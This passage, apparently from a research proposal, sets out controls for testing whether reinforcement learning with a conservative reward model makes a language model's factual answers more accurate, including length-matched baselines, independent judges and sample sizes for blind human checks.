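The last three should use the same scoring for true and false claims, the same prompts and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, with several runs of each. They should also use the same number of checked answers, to show whether the checks are better used to train a reward model or to score the policy directly.

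The base model has to be current because a stronger model's guesses about unfamiliar subjects may be true more often, which would make the conservative recipe less effective. Researchers should measure how often these guesses are true before training, and report all results separately for familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If the default explains the benefit, most of the benefit should appear on unfamiliar subjects.

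To compare answers of equal length, researchers could request a fixed number of facts from each model. They could also take the original model's answers and delete the claims it is least confident about until they contain as many claims as the trained model's answers. If the trained model's answers are no more accurate than these trimmed ones, reinforcement learning has improved accuracy no more than a simple filter would.

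The final judge should be a different language model from the one that labeled the training data, and should use different sources. A blind human check would need about 315 claims from each policy, ideally one per answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap like the one Kang and colleagues measured on biographies. Detecting a five-point gap with the same chance would take about 1,500 claims from each policy. The human labelers should also mark filler, list important omissions and record whether the answer admits them.

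If the conservative reward model does better than the standard one but worse than the checker, it would be worth using mainly where search is too slow, too expensive or impossible. If it does no better than fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers, developers could skip the reward model and reinforcement learning.
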